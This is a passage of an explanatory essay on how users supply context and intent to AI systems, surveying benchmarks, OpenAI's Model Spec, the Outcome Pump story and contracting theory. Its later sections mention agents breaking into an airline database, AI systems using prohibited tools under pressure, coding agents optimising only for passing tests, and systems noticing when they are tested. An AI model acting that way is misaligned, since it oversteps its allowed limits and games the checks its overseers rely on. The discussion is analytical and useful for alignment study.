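Yang and colleagues also had a program search for the best selection of requirements to state, using Llama-3.3-70B. The program dropped about half of the requirements, which made the prompts more than 40% shorter, and the results met 3.8% more of the requirements on average. People seem to be poor at choosing requirements themselves. Models met 65.2% of the requirements that the researchers took from existing prompts without being told them. A user who often reuses a prompt can test a line by deleting it and seeing whether the results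 get worse.

Long inputs can also make models perform worse even when they add no requirements. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant text with blank space, leaving almost nothing to distract the models. Performance still tended to fall as the input grew, wherever the evidence was placed relative to the question. There were exceptions, such as Gemini's score on school arithmetic problems, which rose by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while keeping the evidence and the difficulty of the task constant, and performance again declined.

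*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) looks inside models for the cause. It uses questions that determine their answer, such as one whose answer is "Berlin". Irrelevant text can weaken a model's support for the right answer even though information about Germany remains available at the point where the model predicts it. Traces of the irrelevant text can also be present there, so a model can do worse without losing the useful information.

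The manager's hundred words are far shorter than the inputs of thousands of tokens in the 2025 study. Length would matter more if she attached the whole company handbook in case some of it was relevant. She could instead paste in only the paragraph about sharing customer data.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

Many software projects contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents on two sets of programming tasks. The files made every agent take more steps and cost more to run. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate, and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and explore more of the code.

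*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness in tests on three Python projects. The study could rule out only gains larger than 10 to 15 percentage points, so it could have missed an improvement as large as GPT-5's in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. Supplying context selectively did reduce how often agents needlessly ran the whole test suite.

These results differ from the gains from completed questions because a coding agent can read the code, so a file that describes how the project is organised mostly repeats what the agent can find out for itself. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* therefore advises developers to include only specific instructions that the code doesn't already contain. The manager's note that she has removed the duplicates would meet this standard, because the system can't tell from the spreadsheet whether two similar rows are a mistake.

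The measure of success also matters. The files in the study of Python projects included style guides and conventions for handling errors. An agent can follow a style guide perfectly without passing any more tests, and the developers may have wanted it to do just what the guide says.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that such files added about 20% to the cost in one test. It recommends not assuming by default that they help, but it doesn't conclude that they never do. A short command specific to the project may save an agent several failed attempts and so lower the total cost. But whoever keeps such a file has to maintain it, because an instruction can become wrong when the project changes.

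### Context the system finds for itself

An assistant that remembers earlier sessions may be able to apply a preference without the user repeating it. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each brings the assistant 20 tasks in a row. The first request in each task always leaves something out, such as a file-naming convention the user chose in an earlier session.

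The benchmark tracks whether the assistant satisfies each unstated wish unprompted, asks a question that brings it out, or does neither, in which case the user eventually has to state it. The *proactivity* score is the share of wishes that the assistant satisfied or asked about, and the *completeness* score is the share of checks that the finished work passes.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
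|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 did nearly as well as the others on the finished work, but its users had to spell out more than half of the wishes they hadn't stated at first. The gap between completeness and proactivity was largest in legal work handed from one person to another, where the models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document but often didn't mention missing papers or next steps.

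To measure the value of memory, the researchers deleted the earlier sessions that some tasks depended on. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5. Memory therefore seems to have saved the users effort more than it improved the work. But the simulated users always supplied whatever the assistant had missed. Real users often don't notice what they have left out, so without memory their finished work could suffer more than it did in this test. The benchmark also includes only wishes that an assistant could infer or learn by asking, so it is a poor guide to how often memory is enough in an office.

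Memory can also mislead a system. Suppose the manager sent the same short request last quarter and was happy when the system removed duplicates. If the system stored "clean up means remove duplicates", it may only remove duplicates this quarter and leave the phone numbers in the agency's copy. Under the earlier rule, the system should ask her unless it is at least 90% sure that she still means the same thing.

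In October 2026, OpenAI added guidance on such cases to its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article for German IT professionals, goes through the new section. Under this guidance, a model shouldn't use context just because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misinterpreted, or inappropriate for the current audience. It also shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, which would prevent the mistake with the duplicates.

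Privacy depends on who will see the result. In one of the Spec's examples, a woman told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. The model can use this when it answers her privately, but a draft to her colleagues mustn't reveal it. An assistant that handles a manager's e-mail, reports and customer records will often hold information from one setting that would be out of place in another. KIberblick advises teams to set their own rules for what goes into a system's memory, and to keep other people's personal data out of it.

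### Instructions as evidence

The makers of coding agents recommend standing instruction files, which put the work of supplying context on the user. OpenAI expects more of the model in its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company writes that its models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes this as grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

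The passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks the model to send an angry e-mail, it can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

Under the Spec, an instruction is more than evidence of what someone wants. KIberblick reports that preferences a model infers from context never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Suppose the manager tells the system to delete the phone numbers from the original file, and the system knows that she calls twenty of those customers every week. If the system treated her instruction only as evidence, it might conclude that she had made a mistake and keep the numbers. Under the Spec, it should tell her about the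 weekly calls before it deletes anything, and leave the decision to her.

Users have to state some preferences even when a system could infer them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't choose one based on what they seem to want to hear. A manager who wants a one-sided case for her campaign therefore has to ask for it, even if her opinion is obvious.

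OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so users can't count on this behaviour. Mowshowitz also argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. This criticism seems to apply to the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

Suppose the manager tells the system to remove all names and addresses from her file, but the agency needs them for a mailing. The system can't satisfy both her instruction and her purpose. It should ask her, but if it can't reach her before the meeting, it has to choose. Removing the names and addresses is safer, because she can send them to the agency later but can't take them back once they're sent.

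## When the user cannot state the background

The manager in that last example knew what she wanted and could have explained it in one phone call. She couldn't have done so if she hadn't yet decided what the meeting was for, or if she could recognise a good result but not describe one. She also couldn't have listed everything the system mustn't do, because the list would never end.

### Goals that are still forming

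*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* is named after the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, orders an enchanted broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. In a *Fantasia interaction*, a system commits to a concrete interpretation of a prompt, though the prompt may be only an early sign of what the user wants. For example, a student asks for the answers to a problem set when an explanation of the ideas would help more. An applicant asks for a draft of a personal statement before working out what story to tell, and someone who is burnt out asks for productivity tips.

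The paper finds several causes in behavioural research. People tend to prefer a quick result to slow planning, which economists call present bias, and they use simple rules of thumb for tasks that feel complicated. They expect an AI system to guess goals they haven't mentioned, and they may not imagine that it could interview them before drafting anything. Much of what they want is also hard to put into words. The systems add to the problem because developers train them to follow instructions as if the user's intent were already complete. A single text box encourages one-shot requests, and a subscription makes each further prompt feel free.

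These interactions can fail in three ways. In *premature execution*, the system finishes the work before the user knows what they want, and the user then has to inspect and repair the result. In *false satisfaction*, the user leaves content but suffers later, as when the tips bring a day's relief and the burnout continues. In *anchoring*, the first answer limits what the user later considers. The applicant may keep editing the model's draft without ever trying a different story.

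Premature execution differs from premature commitment, in which a system starts on one reading of a request while others remain likely. If the manager wants personal data removed and the system tidies the formatting, it has missed an intention she could have stated. But if she wrote "Clean up the customer spreadsheet" only because her boss told her to bring the file, and she hasn't thought about what the agency will do with it, there is no intention for the system to find.

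The paper mainly criticises machine-learning methods, including many designed to ask questions, for treating users as oracles who know exactly what they want. In an assistance game, for instance, the human already knows θ, and most personalisation assumes a stable profile that the system can gradually uncover. The earlier calculation that made a question to the manager worth 9 points has the same weakness, because it assumed that her answer would settle the task. If she hasn't decided, she may make up an answer on the spot.

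The proposed remedy is a system that chooses whether to suggest other ways to help, ask for missing facts, help the user work out a goal, or produce the result once the goal is clear enough. The paper also suggests that a general-purpose model could recognise what kind of task it faces and which stage the user has reached. A writer who is still looking for ideas needs different help from one who is polishing sentences. The paper acknowledges, however, that a prompt is a very weak sign of someone's state of mind.

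This position paper brings together other people's findings and doesn't test its own remedies. The researchers tried two existing question-asking models on scenarios like the student's, but they compared the replies by reading them and didn't measure the effect on users. Some of the studies they cite are encouraging. In one, an assistant that asked probing questions before giving advice improved people's decisions. But the researchers point out that most such studies cover a single kind of task with small samples.

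### When helping becomes steering

A system that helps someone form a goal also influences the goal. The paper's argument about anchoring also applies to the remedies it proposes, because a first question can limit a user's thinking just as a first draft can. If the system asks the undecided manager whether the meeting is about winning customers back or cutting costs, she may pick one and never think of a third purpose.

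The idea of false satisfaction carries a different risk, because someone has to judge what would be good for the user in the long run. The student may already understand the material and want to check some answers. A system that withholds the solutions would then be acting on its own assumption about what the student needs, which is close to what OpenAI's Model Spec warns against.

Simply doing what the prompt asks also steers the user, probably more than asking a question does, because a finished draft settles the structure, tone and theme at once, while a question usually raises one topic. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the paper proposes a suitable measure, *path dependence*, which is how strongly the final result resembles the model's first suggestion. Researchers could also apply it to questions by giving similar users different opening questions and checking whether they end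 up with different goals.

The manager can reduce both risks by telling the system that she hasn't decided. She might write, "I don't know yet what the agency needs, so help me work that out before you touch the file." This is useful context, although it doesn't specify a task. She can also supply relevant information, such as the agency's last e-mail, but she still has to make the decision herself.

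### Goals that change during the work

People also change their minds halfway through a task. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user's request changed in three ways. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal a new fact ("I am vegan"), revise an earlier one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a table). Each conversation ended with the user wanting what the original problem asked for, so the original answer still applied. The main test used two changes of each kind.

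| Model | Arithmetic, one message | Arithmetic, changing request | Search, one message | Search, changing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% | 78.5% | 36.0% | 15.0% |

Revisions alone lowered scores only slightly. GPT 5.5 solved 97.0% of the arithmetic problems with two revisions, but 87.5% with two task switches. On programming tasks, the scores of three of the nine models fell to zero. At least some of these models had reached their tool-call limit, so that result reflects how they used their tool calls more than how well they followed the user.

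After task switches, GPT 5.5 answered 65% of database questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 75% when each message repeated everything the user currently wanted, and was 80% when it received the whole request at once. A manager who has changed direction several times would probably do even better by copying the final version of the request into a new conversation, which removes the old requests.

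Requests can do harm even after the user withdraws them. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which users replaced some requirements and withdrew others. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. In the hardest version, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed perfectly fell from 59.2% to 18.4%, and the other seven models had similar losses. The length of the conversations wasn't the main cause. Conversations with as many turns but no changes scored 0.734 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while those with changes scored 0.469. The hardest conversations were extreme, though, averaging 37 turns in a larger set built the same way.

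In both of these tests, users announce their changes. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users leave some changes unannounced, so the system has to ask to discover them. The users also have limited patience. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, a system that never asked questions succeeded 50% of the time, while the best system that asked succeeded 72% of the time. On web shopping, the gain was smaller, from 53% to 58%.

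Some of the silent changes occur when the system's question makes the user reconsider. The researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulated users, so it isn't evidence that the questions steer real people. They also fixed the number of opportunities for change in advance, so that systems that asked more wouldn't face more changes. The study also includes real conversations, from 16,596 sessions on a commercial agent platform. Among sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they intended.

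Scripted users always have a definite goal, even when it changes, so these tests can measure how well a system keeps up with a user's new decision but not how it affects someone who is still undecided.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell, and researchers call the part they can't tell *tacit knowledge*. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Similarly, the manager may know at a glance whether a summary page is right for the board, even though the best description she can offer is "make it look professional". She already has a standard, unlike someone with an unformed goal, so the system can learn it from her, though not by asking her to define it.

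A user who cannot state the background can give examples instead. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the agenda, directly programming a rule to identify cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, but people can build a system that learns to do so from examples. The manager could likewise attach three summaries that the board liked.

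Three good examples may share features that don't matter, such as blue headings, just as a sentence about a duck in a canyon could illustrate either of two rules. A near miss helps to separate these features from the ones that matter. If she adds a page that the board disliked even though it had blue headings, the system can infer that the headings weren't what made the other pages good.

Drafts also help because people often notice a preference only when something violates it. The manager may not know that she dislikes pie charts in board papers until she sees one. Interface designers use short previews for this purpose, as *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* describes, and some show several outputs side by side. Several very different rough drafts are probably safer than one polished draft, which could anchor her to its choices.

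Comparing drafts requires no description at all, but it is slow. Suppose the system can produce 64 versions of the page and only one is what she wants. Identifying it takes log₂(64), or 6 bits of information, and a choice between two drafts gives at most one bit, so she has to make at least six choices. If the drafts are so similar that she picks the worse one with probability e, each choice gives at most

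1 − [e × log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1/(1 − e))]

bits. For e = 0.2, this is 0.28 bits, and she would need about 22 choices. It makes sense for her to state whatever she can, such as "one page, no logos", and save comparisons for the rest.

More context therefore helps with tacit knowledge, provided it includes samples and reactions as well as descriptions. The system also has to be able to learn from them, which Claude Fable 5.1 failed to do with Epoch AI's charts.

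### The burning building

Someone who can state a goal clearly may still be unable to list its limits. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), illustrates this with a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which has no mind and can only make some outcomes more likely by resetting time when others occur. If it resets time with probability 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, heads survives 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the odds become 99 to 1 for tails. In general,

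new probability ∝ original probability × (1 − probability of a reset)

The person shows the device a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. The device also has a button for users who regret a wish, and makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will press it. As the person reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them.

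Suppose the person had ruled out explosions. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The person could also rule out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire, but there would always be another case.

Yudkowsky argues that people don't carry a list of forbidden plans in their heads. They reject an explosion because they foresee that it would kill the mother, usually before it even comes to mind as a plan. To write such judgements into the wish, the person would have to record a verdict on every possible course of events. Wishing for her to stay alive isn't enough, because the person also cares whether she is burned or terrified, and would rather not lose the family dog, though they would accept losing it to save her. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share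 all of the user's standards of judgement, and then the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

The story's outcome depends on how strongly the device favours greater distances. Suppose that without the device, the chance that firefighters carry the mother 30 metres away is 1 in 100, and the chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres is 1 in a million. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the device weights 100 metres more than 10,000 times as heavily as 30 metres. With weights in proportion to distance, a rescue would be about 3,000 times as likely as an explosion, but the device would do little to help, and the mother would most likely stay inside. A system that sticks to what people usually do avoids many disasters that nobody thought to forbid, but it loses some of that protection as it searches harder for unusual ways to score well.

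Stating the purpose helps here, as it does with the spreadsheet. "I want her alive and unhurt" rules out both the explosion and the fall, but it doesn't settle what to do if the only way to reach her endangers a firefighter.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for an AI system with contracts. In theory, a *complete contingent contract* would specify what the person doing the work receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts almost never do. If a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the parties presumably don't expect the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the agreement includes neither exception.

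Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of these apply to AI systems too. The parties can't foresee everything, and covering every case they do foresee would cost too much. A court can't enforce a term about something that nobody can observe or describe clearly, just as a developer can't reward behaviour that nobody knows how to measure. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

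Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk round the vase. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract, including one against breaking the employer's property. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose future work, and she may feel ashamed.

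A developer can't solve the problem by giving the robot a list of such norms. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients regard the vase as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the robot instead needs to predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are, and to weigh that as a reason against an action. This differs from learning the user's preferences, because a community may condemn something that the user would allow.

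Adding more terms can make matters worse. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, because it rewards only the part of the job that is easy to measure. If the manager tells a system she will judge it by how many rows it finishes in an hour, she may get careless work on the rows that need thought.

The manager therefore doesn't have to state rules that custom already covers, such as a ban on selling her customer list. She only has to mention what is unusual about her company. But she can't anticipate every conflict between norms, such as privacy laws that differ between her customers' countries, so she needs a system that stops and asks when it meets one she didn't foresee.

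### A genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what a user asked for, including its unspoken assumptions, and what the system did. People usually fill in such assumptions themselves. A friend who goes to get coffee won't bring back a bag of raw beans or take a cup from a stranger, although nobody told them not to. The measure's name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

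They distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the request too literally and delivers something the user never wanted, such as a coffee plantation. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does harm in the process, for instance by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Ordinary mistakes, such as returning the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's, don't count as either kind.

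The test would place agents in a closed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Judges would ask what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan would score each system on its worst behaviour and weight failures by the harm they would cause. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, one agent buys the wrong coffee 50 times, with a harm of 1 each time, and another hacks an airline once, with a harm of 1,000. The second agent does 20 times as much harm even though it fails only once. The score would also have to penalise agents that refuse or ask endless questions, because an agent could otherwise score well by doing nothing.

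The essay is a proposal, with no formula and no results. One reader objected that a test can cover only a tiny part of what an AI system might do, and that systems can tell, or soon will be able to tell, when someone is testing them. The reasonable-person standard also has a limit. If a hundred managers send the clean-up request with no further context, tidying the formatting is a reasonable interpretation every time, so a system could get a perfect score and still disappoint 40 of them. The coefficient would detect a system that ignores common knowledge, but it would miss failures that happen because the system lacks information only the manager has.

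### Knowing what the user means, and acting on it

An agent that hacks an airline may not have realised that the traveller would object, or it may have realised and done it anyway. A test that records only behaviour doesn't distinguish these two alignment problems, which need different remedies. The first is getting a system to know what the user means, and the second is getting it to act on that knowledge.

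In the earlier rule for deciding when to ask, context improves b, the system's probabilities for what the user wants, but doesn't guarantee that the system maximises U, the value to the user. If training has produced a coding agent that optimises only for passing tests, it will choose whichever action passes the most tests, however well it understands that the user wanted a working program.

The MIRI agenda that Barnett quotes notes that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this gives them no reason to give up contraceptives. In the same way, a system could come to understand what its developers meant by an objective and still pursue the objective they actually gave it.

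Barnett accepts this argument but thinks language models have weakened an older worry. He sees a third problem between understanding human values and caring about them, that of specifying them in a form people can use. A system that only understands those values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 would tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an average person, and that it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. If he is right, nobody has to write out human morality by hand, and specifying values is easier than MIRI's writers had suggested.

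Barnett expected MIRI's writers to reply that getting a system to care had always been the hard part, and he answers that they had described both parts as hard. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky rejects reading it as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He writes that the essay is about how complex those values are, which affects what developers would have to get a superintelligence to want.

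Barnett seems right about ordinary requests. A current language model could easily explain why an explosion is a bad way to get someone's mother out of a building. His conclusion is less secure if developers use a model's judgements as a target for another system. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. That is a small risk for a person who checks a single plan, but a system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the model approves, and if those score highest on its objective, it will choose one of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law (which Schneier and Raghavan also cite), the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

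Supplying context is a rough way to tell the two alignment problems apart. If an agent stops breaking into databases once the traveller tells it not to, it probably lacked information. In a test that Schneier and Raghavan mention, AI systems under pressure used tools that their instructions explicitly prohibited, so they had the information. They may still have lost track of the instruction, as models do with requests that a user has changed. Developers can check for this by having the system state the rule just before it acts, much as Tack and colleagues had a model state the user's current intent after each turn. If the system states the rule correctly and then breaks it, explaining the rule again is unlikely to help.
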